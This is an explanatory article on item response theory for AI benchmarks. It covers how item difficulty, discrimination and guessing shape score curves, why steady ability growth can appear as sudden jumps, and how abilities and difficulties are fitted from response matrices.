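# Item Difficulty and Item Response Theory in AI Benchmark Progress Curves

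## What are item difficulty, latent ability and a benchmark progress curve?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. Graders usually mark each answer either right or wrong, and a model's main score is the percentage of items it gets right. Analysts plot these scores against the models' release dates to draw a progress curve, which they use to judge how fast AI is advancing and whether it advances steadily or in leaps.

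The percentage depends on both how capable the AI model is and how hard the items are. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical formulas for separating the two. Psychometricians, the statisticians of educational and psychological testing, developed it for examinations, and AI researchers later adopted it. IRT gives each test taker a number for ability and each item a number for difficulty. It places both on the same scale, called the latent scale because nobody observes either number directly. A formula called a response model, as distinct from the AI model being tested, then converts the two numbers into the probability that the test taker solves the item.

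### Why percent correct depends on the items

Suppose four AI models attempt six items. The results below are invented; 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | All six | Items 1–3 | Items 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
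| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 100% | 67% |

The same AI model, B, scores 100% on a benchmark made of items 1–3, tying with D, and zero on one made of items 4–6, tying with A. The gap between B and D grows from zero on the easy items to 67 percentage points on the hard ones. The ranking can also change, since B beats C on items 1–3 but loses to C on items 4–6. Items 1 and 6 don't help rank the models, because every model solves item 1 and none solves item 6, but they still affect the percentages.

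Researchers call such a table a response matrix, and real ones are much bigger. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses one with 4,416 language models and 21,176 questions.

The same thing happens with real systems. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) studied a task in which the test taker reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). They used an easier set of items, on whose answers all five annotators had agreed, and a harder set, on which only four had. Nearly a thousand crowd workers answered each set, and their responses were used to build an ability scale where 0 is the average worker and 1 is one standard deviation above. When a neural network was tested on the contradiction items, its accuracy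 fell from 87.9% on the easier set to 78.9% on the harder one, while its estimated ability rose from 1.54 to 1.78. On neutral items, its accuracy fell from 88% to 83%, but its estimated ability hardly changed (0.42 and 0.44). On the easier entailment items, the network scored 96.5% but ranked only at the 45th percentile of the crowd, because almost everyone found those items easy.

The comparison is slightly rough because the paper computes accuracy on a larger set of items than it uses for ability, and fits the two sets separately. The two ability scales therefore match only if the two crowds were about equal in ability, which is plausible because both came from the same pool of workers.

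### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, credit the underlying idea to the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Lord observed in the early 1950s that a person's score depends on the test, even when it is a "true score" free of random error. The same person has a lower true score on a hard test than on an easy one. Ability, in Lord's sense, does not depend on which items the examiner picks. It can still change over time, through teaching for a student or further training for an AI model.

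Ability, written θ (theta), is the unobserved quantity that a response model assigns to an AI model to explain its pattern of right and wrong answers. θ may correspond to a single property of the AI model, but Truong and Koyejo describe a rival view in which the items draw on many connected skills and θ is just a convenient summary of them.

IRT also redefines difficulty, placing it on the same scale as ability. Leaving guessing aside, an item's difficulty, written b, is the ability at which an AI model has a 50% chance of solving it. In classical test theory, the older approach, difficulty is the proportion of test takers who solve the item, so it depends on who took the test. Half of the four AI models above solve item 4, but if only C and D had taken the test, the proportion would have been 100%.

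The simplest response model is the one-parameter logistic (1PL), or Rasch, formula:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. The chance of success depends only on the difference between θ and b. It is 50% when the two are equal, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and a negative ability is simply one below that zero.

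The Rasch formula treats all items as equally good at telling strong test takers from weak ones. The two-parameter formula (2PL) drops that restriction by adding the discrimination, a:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A larger a makes the chance of success rise more steeply as ability passes b. The slope at b is a/4, so for an item with a = 2, a gain of 0.1 in ability from b adds about five percentage points to the chance of success.

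On multiple-choice items even a hopeless test taker is sometimes right. The three-parameter formula (3PL) allows for this with a floor, c:

$$P(\text{right}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

With four options and blind guessing, c would be about 0.25. The chance of success at θ = b is (1 + c)/2, halfway between the floor and certainty, or 62.5% in this case. Setting c to 0 gives the 2PL, and also setting a to 1 gives the Rasch formula. Some textbooks put a constant D in the exponent, which only changes the units of a.

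Take one item with difficulty b = 1 and three AI models with abilities 0, 1 and 2:

| Ability θ | 1PL | 2PL, a = 2 | 3PL, a = 2, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 91% |

For the weakest AI model, the gap θ − b is −1, and multiplying by a = 2 gives −2. Since e² is about 7.39, the 2PL chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + 7.39) = 0.119, and the 3PL chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.119 = 0.339. Raising the discrimination increases the difference between the weakest and strongest AI models' chances from 46 to 76 percentage points, and allowing for guessing reduces it to 57.

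An item is most useful for measuring test takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. When their ability is far above or below it, the outcome is nearly certain, so a tester learns almost nothing. Issa Mattos, Ruud and colleagues (2021), in *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison*, found this problem when they fitted the 2PL to two well-known suites for comparing optimisation algorithms (programs that search for the best solution to a problem). Most of the problems in one suite were too hard for the algorithms and discriminated poorly between them. The other suite discriminated well, but many of its problems were too easy.

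Psychometricians disagree about which formula to use, and the choice affects how a benchmark score should be interpreted. Under the Rasch formula, the number of right answers captures all the information the answers contain about ability. If one AI model's ability exceeds another's by 1, its odds of success are also 2.7 times as high on every item, because the difficulty b cancels out. Followers of Rasch consider these properties essential to measurement and would discard items that do not fit. Other psychometricians reply that real items differ in discrimination and that discarding them wastes information. When discrimination varies, however, the ability estimate depends on which items an AI model solved. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, an argument for grounding AI tests in an explicit theory of capability, point out that two AI models with the same accuracy can then receive different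 abilities. Formulas that let discrimination vary seem a more natural fit for AI benchmarks, since benchmark builders rarely write items with Rasch's requirements in mind, but the evaluator loses the simple link between percent correct and ability.

All three formulas assume that, once ability is fixed, success on one item is independent of success on another. They also treat success as a matter of chance, but at "temperature zero", a setting that removes deliberate randomness from the output, an AI model will often give the same answer every time. A 50% chance is then best read as meaning that a model of that ability solves about half the items of that difficulty. Jo and Wilson raise the more serious objection that an AI model's errors vary systematically with the wording of a question and the settings of the test, rather than randomly, as the formulas assume. An estimated ability therefore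 depends partly on the wording and settings the testers chose.

### From examinations to language models

Lord set out the theory in a doctoral thesis published in 1952, when psychometricians called it latent trait theory. Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic formulas and ways to estimate their parameters in reports from 1957 and 1958. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter version in a 1960 book. Truong and Koyejo note that this formula had already appeared elsewhere, and that Rasch added the requirement that comparisons between people should not depend on the items used. IRT is now central to building and scoring large standardised tests, including the SAT and the Graduate Record Examinations.

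Researchers began applying item response theory to AI in the 2010s. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) adapted the idea of a response curve to artificial agents in simple simulated environments. In 2016, *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, treated 128 classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) as the test takers and individual data points as the items, after a preliminary study that had used only one type of classifier. In the same year, Lalor and colleagues brought the method to language processing, using people's answers to set the scale. Later work used answers from AI models instead. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) tested 18 language models at five stages of training each, which made 90 test takers. It included the partly trained versions because a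 pool of uniformly strong AI models can give a poor fit.

In 2026 Jo and Wilson called IRT the "bedrock" of contemporary AI evaluation. Scaling laws relate an AI model's performance to the resources behind it, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the Rasch formula to estimate them from far fewer questions. Two of the field's main conferences that year carried papers on auditing benchmarks with IRT and on tests in which each question depends on earlier answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which cites both, extends IRT from right-or-wrong marks to probabilities.

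### Score curves, progress curves and jumps

Averaging the success chances over all n items of a benchmark gives the score that an AI model of ability θ should expect:

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(\theta)$$

This is the score curve, which psychometricians call the test characteristic curve. On a benchmark of three Rasch items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, an AI model with ability 1 has success chances of 88%, 73% and 50%, so its expected score is 70%. On a harder benchmark with difficulties 1, 2 and 3, its expected score is 30%. Harder items shift the whole curve to the right, as Hambleton and Jones explain, so the same ability produces a lower score.

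The score curve is also nonlinear. On the easier of these two benchmarks, abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to expected scores of 50%, 70%, 85% and 94%, so each additional unit of ability adds fewer points than the one before.

A progress curve shows how AI performance changes over time. If θ(t) is the ability of the best AI model available at date t, the expected benchmark score at that date is S(θ(t)), and the curve's shape depends on both the growth of ability and the spread of item difficulties. When most items have similar difficulty, steady growth in ability can produce a sudden rise in the score. Analysts can also estimate abilities and difficulties together from a response matrix, then plot the estimated abilities against model release dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from dozens of benchmarks, is a progress curve of this kind.

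Progress curves usually follow the frontier, meaning the AI models that had the highest estimated ability when they were released. A jump is a rise between successive frontier models that is well above what the trend predicts for the time between them. For example, if frontier scores have been rising by one point a month, a frontier model released four months after the last one and scoring 15 points higher is a jump, because the trend predicted a rise of four points. Volatility is how much the pace of true progress varies around its trend over the whole path, excluding measurement error. Yearly ability gains of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 units have the same total as gains of 0.2, 2.3 and 0.5, but the second path is much more volatile.

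A jump in a benchmark score can reflect a leap in AI ability or steady growth, and the percentages alone cannot show which happened. People often take such a jump as evidence that ability itself can leap. If ability can leap from one frontier model to the next, safety tests on today's models are a poor guide to what the next ones will do, and warnings may come late or not at all. If ability was climbing steadily and only the score jumped, a forecaster who had been tracking ability could have seen the rise coming. Truong and Koyejo warn of "mistaking leaderboard ascent for scientific progress". It is just as easy to mistake a flat score for a lack of progress, because a benchmark whose items are all far too hard will stay near zero through years of real improvement.

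## How can steady growth in ability produce a sudden jump in a benchmark score?

The score curve is the average of the individual item curves, so it rises fastest at the abilities where many item curves rise together. If most items have nearly the same difficulty, and a small gain in ability turns near-certain failure on an item into near-certain success, the scores of steadily improving AI models can stay near zero for years and then rise sharply within months.

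### Items with an exact threshold

The effect is easiest to see when every AI model with ability below an item's difficulty fails the item and every model with ability above it succeeds. The social scientist Louis Guttman built an early theory of measurement on such items. *Item Response Theory* (Verhelst, 2004) shows that, for ten items, Guttman's theory permits only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers. One forbidden pattern is enough to refute the theory, so researchers nearly always have to reject it for real data.

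As an idealisation it is still useful. An AI model of ability θ solves the items whose difficulty is at most θ and no others, so its score is simply the share of such items:

$$S(\theta) = F(\theta)$$

Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution of difficulty. Its slope at any point is the density of items there, meaning the share of the benchmark's items per unit of ability.

Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 items have difficulties between 2.0 and 2.2, and the other 40 lie evenly between 0 and 4. Ability starts at 0 and grows by one unit a year. The score takes two years to reach 20%, gains 62 points in the next ten weeks, and then takes almost two more years to gain the last 18. Ability grows at the same rate throughout, but the score jumps when the AI models pass through the narrow range of difficulty that contains most of the items.

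A weaker version of this holds for items without exact thresholds. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score as an integral over difficulty, which in the notation used here is

$$S(\theta) = \int P(\theta, b)\, f(b)\, db$$

where f(b) is the density of items at difficulty b, and P(θ, b) is the chance that an AI model of ability θ solves an item of that difficulty. The AI model's ability enters only through P, and the builder's choice of items only through f.

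### Spread and noise together

Real items have gradual curves, which make the jump less sudden. To calculate by how much, we can assume that an AI model succeeds on an item if its ability θ is at least b + ε, where b is the item's difficulty and ε is a random disturbance that averages zero. The disturbance represents everything else that affects the outcome, such as wording that happens to suit one AI model and not another.

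An AI model's expected score is the probability that it solves an item picked at random from the benchmark. It solves the item if difficulty plus noise, b + ε, is at most its ability, θ. The score curve is therefore still a cumulative distribution, but of b + ε instead of b alone.

When both parts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the answer is exact. Let the difficulties have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let the noise have standard deviation s. The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, so

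$$S(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The square root is the combined width of the benchmark, w for short. Items with small s are sharp, since their curves rise steeply, and items with large s are noisy. A logistic item with discrimination a behaves almost exactly like a normal one with s = 1.7/a, and the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. A Rasch item, with a = 1, therefore has s of about 1.7.

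Two results follow. The score curve is steepest at θ = μ, where its slope is

$$S'(\mu) = \frac{1}{w\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.40}{w}$$

And because a standard normal variable has a 10% chance of falling below −1.28 and a 10% chance of exceeding 1.28, the score goes from 10% to 90% while ability grows by 2.56w. If ability grows by g units a year, the climb takes

$$T_{10\to 90} = \frac{2.56\,\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}{g}\ \text{years}$$

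### Three benchmarks and one rate of growth

Let ability grow by exactly one unit a year, and compare three benchmarks that differ only in τ and s.

| Benchmark | τ | s | Combined width w | Years from 10% to 90% | Points gained from μ − ½ to μ + ½ | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered and sharp | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 89 | 0.7 |
| Clustered and noisy | 0.3 | 1 | 1.04 | 2.7 | 37 | 2.4 |
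| Spread out and noisy | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 8.1 | 13 | 7.4 |

One year's progress raises the score from 6% to 94% on the clustered, sharp benchmark, but only from 44% to 56% on the spread-out, noisy one. The last column shows how much notice forecasters have of the halfway point once the score reaches 1%, which is about nine months on the clustered, sharp benchmark and more than seven years on the spread-out, noisy one.

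A sudden jump requires items that are both sharp and close together in difficulty. The spread of difficulties and the width of each item's response curve combine through their squares, so the larger of the two mostly determines how long the climb takes. On the clustered, noisy benchmark, giving every item exactly the same difficulty would shorten the climb only from 2.7 years to 2.6. On the spread-out benchmark, making the items ten times as sharp would shorten it only from 8.1 years to 7.7. The common explanation for a sudden rise, that the questions were all about equally hard, is therefore incomplete.

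How clustered and sharp the items must be to produce a jump also depends on how fast ability grows. How long the score takes to rise depends on the combined width divided by the growth rate. If ability grew by ten units a year, even the spread-out, noisy benchmark would go from 10% to 90% in under ten months. Identical Rasch items, the most tightly clustered set possible, still need 4.4 units of ability growth for the same rise, so they produce a jump only if AI models gain those 4.4 units quickly.

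Classroom exercises in Baker (2001), *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, show separately how item discrimination and the spread of item difficulties affect the score curve. Five items of equal difficulty with discriminations of 0.4 and 0.8 give a shallow, almost straight curve, whose slope works out at 14 points per unit of ability at the midpoint. With discriminations of 1.6 and 1.9 and difficulties just as tightly clustered, the slope is 43 points. Another exercise plots ten Rasch items with difficulties from −3 to 1.5. The score rises almost in a straight line over four units of ability, at about 15 points per unit, whereas ten identical Rasch items would reach 25.

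Both conditions vary among real benchmarks. A τ of 0.3 is plausible, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports a spread of 0.29 for the language test HellaSwag, though on a scale with its own unit. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on sharpness. The researchers lined up six AI models from weakest to strongest and gave each model every item 20 times. For each item, they measured how much of the line-up the middle half of the improvement took up. Items from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had the widest transitions on average in all three line-ups tested. In the line-up of Qwen3 models, items from the trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA had much narrower transitions. These widths count positions in a ranking, so they don't convert directly into s. They also exclude items with a flat fitted curve, which made up 62% of PopQA's items in the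 Qwen3 line-up. Still, they make it doubtful that one value of s fits every benchmark.

Analysts often fit a single curve to a whole benchmark without looking at its items. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model each benchmark's score as a logistic function of an AI model's capability, with a slope α that they take to reflect the spread of task difficulty. In the normal case α is about 1.7/w, so it depends on item noise as well as spread. A steep fitted curve is good evidence that the items are both clustered and sharp relative to the scale. A shallow one could come from widely spread difficulties, noisy items, or both. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grew by 0.55 of their units a year. At that pace, a score takes about 8/α years to climb from 10% to 90%, which is eight years for a slope of 1 and less than one year for a slope of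 10.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) define a benchmark's validity as a sum over its items, with each item counting more the closer its difficulty is to the ability of the best current AI models. Without their corrections for leaked items and unequal weights, this sum has the same form as the slope of the score curve. So a benchmark separates rival AI models best while its score is jumping.

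### Two clusters and a plateau

A benchmark's difficulties can also form more than one cluster. A builder might combine textbook exercises with olympiad problems and include little in between. Suppose half the items have difficulties around −2 and half around +2, with τ = 0.3 and s = 0.1 within each half:

$$S(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta + 2}{0.32}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - 2}{0.32}\right)$$

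If ability again grows by one unit a year, the score climbs from 5% to 45% in about ten months. It then takes 2.7 years to rise from 49% to 51%, and climbs from 55% to 95% in another ten months. Someone who saw only the scores might describe a breakthrough, a long stall and a second breakthrough, even though ability grew at the same pace throughout.

Noise makes the plateau less flat. If s is 1, the score gains about 6 points a year in the middle and 19 points a year at the two steepest places. With Rasch items (s = 1.7), it gains about 12 points a year at all three places. In general, two equal clusters produce a slowdown only if their centres are more than 2w apart. Baker notes that plateaus in a score curve reflect a mixture of items with very different properties.

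Sun and colleagues consider an AI model that improves only on items within a band of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap between neighbouring items. They prove that in the worst case, where the whole band falls inside the gap, no statistical test can detect the improvement better than chance, however often the evaluator repeats the benchmark. They found gaps of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range in 8 of the 25 benchmarks they examined.

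The theorem allows for gains confined to a narrow band of difficulty, as happens when items have exact ability thresholds. But Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties with the Rasch formula, under which any gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item at least a little. If that formula is roughly right, a large gap in difficulty slows the score's growth but doesn't stop it.

A score can also stall because gains on some items cancel losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, into ten groups by difficulty. They compared 56 AI models trained with increasing amounts of computing power. As computing power increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose.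 These opposite movements roughly cancelled until performance on the easy questions began to rise again, after which the overall score climbed sharply.

One of the hard questions is about where heat does *not* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller AI models put an average probability of 29% on an option that would be right without the negation, and only 18% on the correct one. This mechanism differs from clustering, because the standard item curves never fall as ability grows. Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions, since they graded difficulty using the answers of the same smaller models whose trends they then plotted. If the smallest models guess, and slightly larger ones lean towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, the sorting will put these questions into opposite groups and make their trends diverge.

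### Guessing floors and faulty answer keys

So far the score has run from 0% to 100%. Guessing raises the bottom of that range, and errors in the benchmark can lower the top, as Ho and colleagues note. With a floor c and a ceiling d, the reported score is

$$S^{*}(\theta) = c + (d - c)\,S(\theta)$$

The lowest expected score on a test is the average of its items' guessing parameters. One of Baker's exercises has five items with parameters of 0.25, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30, so even the weakest test takers can expect 1.2 right answers out of five, or 24%.

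If c is 25% and 5% of the items have a wrong answer key, the score can only rise from 25% to 95%. The 89-point rise on the clustered, sharp benchmark shrinks to 62 points, but it takes just as long and still looks like a jump.

A floor distorts the curve more at the start of the climb, where it hides early progress. On a 200-item test with four options, the standard error of a pure guesser's score is about 3 percentage points. A cautious evaluator might wait for a score two standard errors above chance, about 31%, before concluding that an AI model is doing better than guessing. By then the model can answer about 8% of the items without guessing. If the spread-out, noisy benchmark were such a test, scores would reach 31% about three years after scores on an open-answer version had reached 1%. Progress would seem to stay at chance level for years and then rise suddenly.

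Conversely, an analyst who expects the curve to end at 100% may mistake a ceiling at 95% for a slowdown in ability, when the AI models have already solved every solvable item. On an item with a wrong answer key, success can fall as ability rises, because weak AI models sometimes guess the keyed answer while strong ones confidently choose the correct one. Psychometricians call this negative discrimination. Hu and colleagues looked for items on which stronger AI models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They flagged 4–8% of the items in the mathematics set MATH and 48–58% of those in GPQA, depending on which AI models they compared. A flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty, but the examples they inspected included faulty questions and scoring errors.

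### Releases that come in steps

Developers release AI models every few months, so even smooth growth in ability reaches the public in steps. If ability grows by one unit a year and a new model comes out every six months, the size of the largest step on the clustered, sharp benchmark depends on the release dates, even with the same trend and items. When the two releases nearest to μ fall a quarter of a unit on either side of it, four successive scores are 1%, 21.5%, 78.5% and 99%, and the largest step is 57 points. When one release lands exactly on μ, the scores around it are 6%, 50% and 94%, and the largest step is 44 points. On the spread-out, noisy benchmark, no six-month step can exceed about 6 points.

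Ho and colleagues estimate the ability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 for the June 2024 version and 1.97 for the October 2024 version. The gain of 0.16 is slightly less than the 0.18 that their frontier trend predicts for four months. On a benchmark with its midpoint halfway between the two estimates, that gain would raise the score by 4 percentage points if the slope α were 1, and by 38 if it were 10.

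### How all-or-nothing scoring differs

Smooth improvement can also look sudden because many tasks take several steps and the grader gives credit only if the final answer is exactly right. People easily confuse this well-known effect with clustered difficulty. If an AI model gets each of k steps right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of solving the item is pᵏ. The table shows this for ten steps when single-step accuracy follows a Rasch curve of difficulty 0.

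| Ability θ | Accuracy on one step | Chance of solving a ten-step item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 11% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 35% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 60% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy on a single step rises by 19 points, while success on the whole item rises by about 80. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many reported "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger AI models, are a product of such scoring. Exact-match scores jump, while measures based on the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) improve smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a hidden score rises gradually and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. The recorded result then goes from 0 to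 1 at a single point, as it does for one of Guttman's items.

All-or-nothing scoring changes the shape of each item's curve, whereas clustering puts the curves at the same place on the ability scale without changing their shape. Giving credit for each correct step smooths a rise caused by all-or-nothing scoring, even on a benchmark with only one item. It doesn't smooth a rise caused by a cluster of one-step questions with steep curves. To smooth that rise, the builder would have to add easier and harder items.

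All-or-nothing scoring steepens an item's success curve less than the table might suggest. The chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of ability for a single step, 3.2 for a ten-step item and 3.1 for a hundred-step item. The scoring mainly makes the item harder, raising the ability needed for a 50% chance of success from 0 for a single step to 2.6 for ten steps and 5.0 for a hundred. The contrast between step accuracy and item success looks dramatic largely because step accuracy is already close to 100% by the time models start to complete whole items.

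The number of steps therefore acts as a kind of difficulty, so a benchmark whose tasks all have about the same number of steps tends to have clustered difficulties. If every task takes ten steps, the score rises from 10% to 90% over 3.2 units of ability. If the benchmark has equal numbers of tasks with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 steps, the same rise takes 5.8 units, even though grading is still all or nothing.

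## How are ability and difficulty estimated from the answers of many AI models?

An analyst estimates abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that make the right and wrong answers in the response matrix most probable. Psychometricians call this calibration.

### From a table of answers to estimates

In this invented table, four AI models attempt five items.

| AI model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Number right |
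|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Number of solvers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |

Let Y_ij be 1 if AI model i solves item j and 0 if it fails, and let P_ij be its chance of success under the Rasch formula. Multiplying the chances of all the observed answers gives the probability of the whole table, called the likelihood:

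$$L(\theta, b) = \prod_i \prod_j P_{ij}^{\,Y_{ij}}\,(1 - P_{ij})^{1 - Y_{ij}}$$

A right answer contributes P to the product L, and a wrong answer contributes 1 − P. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the abilities and difficulties that maximize L.

Set item 5 aside for a moment and start with every ability and difficulty at 0. Each of the other 16 answers then has a 50% chance, so the table has a probability of 1 in 65,536. To see which way to move each number, Truong and Koyejo derive the slope of the log-likelihood:

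$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_j (Y_{ij} - P_{ij})$$

The adjustment to an AI model's ability depends on the number of items it solved minus the number the formula predicted it would solve. Model A solved one item when the formula predicted two, so its ability should come down. Model D solved three, so its ability should go up. Difficulties move the opposite way. Three models solved item 1 when the formula predicted two, so the item's difficulty should come down from its starting value.

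Suppose each estimate moves by half the gap between its expected and actual totals. A and item 1 fall to −0.5, while D and item 4 rise to 0.5. A's expected total is now 1.52 items, which is still too high, so the analyst repeats the step until every expected total matches the actual one. The abilities settle at −1.29 for A, 0 for B and C, and 1.29 for D. The difficulties settle at −1.29 for item 1, 0 for items 2 and 3, and 1.29 for item 4. A now has a 50% chance of solving item 1, about 21.5% for each of items 2 and 3, and 7% for item 4. These probabilities add up to 1, the number of items A solved. The probability of the table has risen to about 1 in 6,800.

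B and C tie even though C missed the easiest item and solved the hardest, because the Rasch formula uses only the totals.

Item 5 has no such solution. Raising its difficulty always makes the four wrong answers slightly more probable, so the estimate increases without limit. The ability estimate also increases without limit for an AI model that solves every item, and decreases without limit for one that solves none.

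### Joint, marginal and Bayesian fitting

This procedure is called joint maximum likelihood because it estimates abilities and difficulties together. Errors in the estimated abilities distort the estimated difficulties, and adding more AI models doesn't fix this because each one brings another unknown ability to estimate from the same few items. Rasch's conditional method avoids the problem by using the probability of which items each model solved, given how many it solved. The abilities cancel out of that probability. For the table above, the conditional method estimates the difficulties of items 1 and 4 as −0.96 and 0.96, and the joint estimates are about a third farther apart. A standard approximation for this stretching factor is n/(n − 1) for n items, which is 1.33 for four items and 1.01 for a hundred.

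Truong and Koyejo consider joint fitting good enough for benchmarks with more than about a hundred items. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of MMLU, avoids joint fitting because of the distortion it introduces, though this should be tiny with thousands of items.

Conditional fitting works only for the Rasch formula. Marginal maximum likelihood also works for the 2PL and 3PL. The analyst assumes that abilities in the pool follow some distribution φ, usually a normal one, and averages over it:

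$$L(b) = \prod_i \int \Big[\prod_j P_j(\theta)^{Y_{ij}}\,(1 - P_j(\theta))^{1 - Y_{ij}}\Big]\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The usual algorithm alternates between using the current difficulties to work out how plausible each ability value is for each AI model and adjusting each item's difficulty until the expected number of solvers equals the actual number. Once the difficulties stop changing, the analyst holds them fixed and estimates the abilities. An AI model with a perfect score now gets a finite ability, because the assumed distribution of abilities makes extreme values improbable. Item 5 still has no finite difficulty, because no distribution is assumed for the difficulties.

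Bayesian fitting restrains both. The analyst gives each unknown a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before anyone sees the answers. The simplest version reports the most probable set of values, while fuller versions draw thousands of plausible sets and use their spread to measure uncertainty. The next table compares joint fitting with two simple Bayesian fits. Both Bayesian fits use normal priors centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for abilities, and differ only in the standard deviation for difficulties.

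| Fit | A | B and C | D | Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no priors | −1.29 | 0 | 1.29 | −1.29 | 0 | 1.29 | infinite |
| Bayesian, difficulty prior 1.5 | −0.62 | −0.13 | 0.35 | −0.81 | −0.09 | 0.64 | 1.51 |
| Bayesian, difficulty prior 3 | −0.58 | −0.06 | 0.45 | −1.04 | −0.06 | 0.93 | 2.56 |

Item 5 now has a difficulty estimate, but it comes largely from the prior. Doubling the prior's width moves that estimate by more than one unit and every other estimate by at most 0.3. The priors also pull estimates towards zero, an effect called shrinkage, and cut the gap between A and D from 2.6 units to about 1. The pull is strong here because each model answered only five items, and it weakens as answers accumulate.

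### Fixing the origin and the unit

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so the analyst has to choose it. They can set the average ability or the average difficulty to zero, fix one item or one AI model at a chosen value, or use priors centred on zero. If item 1 were fixed at 0, the joint estimates would become 0 for A, 1.29 for B and C, and 2.59 for D.

The 2PL also does not determine the unit of the scale. Its predictions depend on a(θ − b), so doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination gives the same predictions. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of ability in the pool to 1. The Rasch formula avoids the problem by fixing every discrimination at 1. None of these conventions guarantees that one unit represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

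Careless use of these conventions can ruin a progress curve. If an analyst refits the scale each year to that year's AI models and sets their average ability to 0, the average will be 0 every year, however fast AI is improving. To make separate fits comparable, the analyst needs some items or AI models that appear in both, and can then shift and stretch one scale until the shared estimates agree. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) split its items into blocks to save computing time, fitted each block separately, and aligned the blocks through the AI models, all of which had answered every item.

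### Item information and precision

An item's Fisher information measures how much its answer narrows down an AI model's ability. Under the 2PL it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P\,(1 - P)$$

An item's information peaks at a²/4 when the model's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b, and falls towards zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. Information sums across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the total.

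If a benchmark has 200 items of equal difficulty and slope 1, each item contributes 0.25 to the information about the ability of a model that scores 50%. The total is 50, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√50, or 0.14. For a model that scores 98%, each item contributes only 0.0196, the total is 3.92, and the standard error is 0.51.

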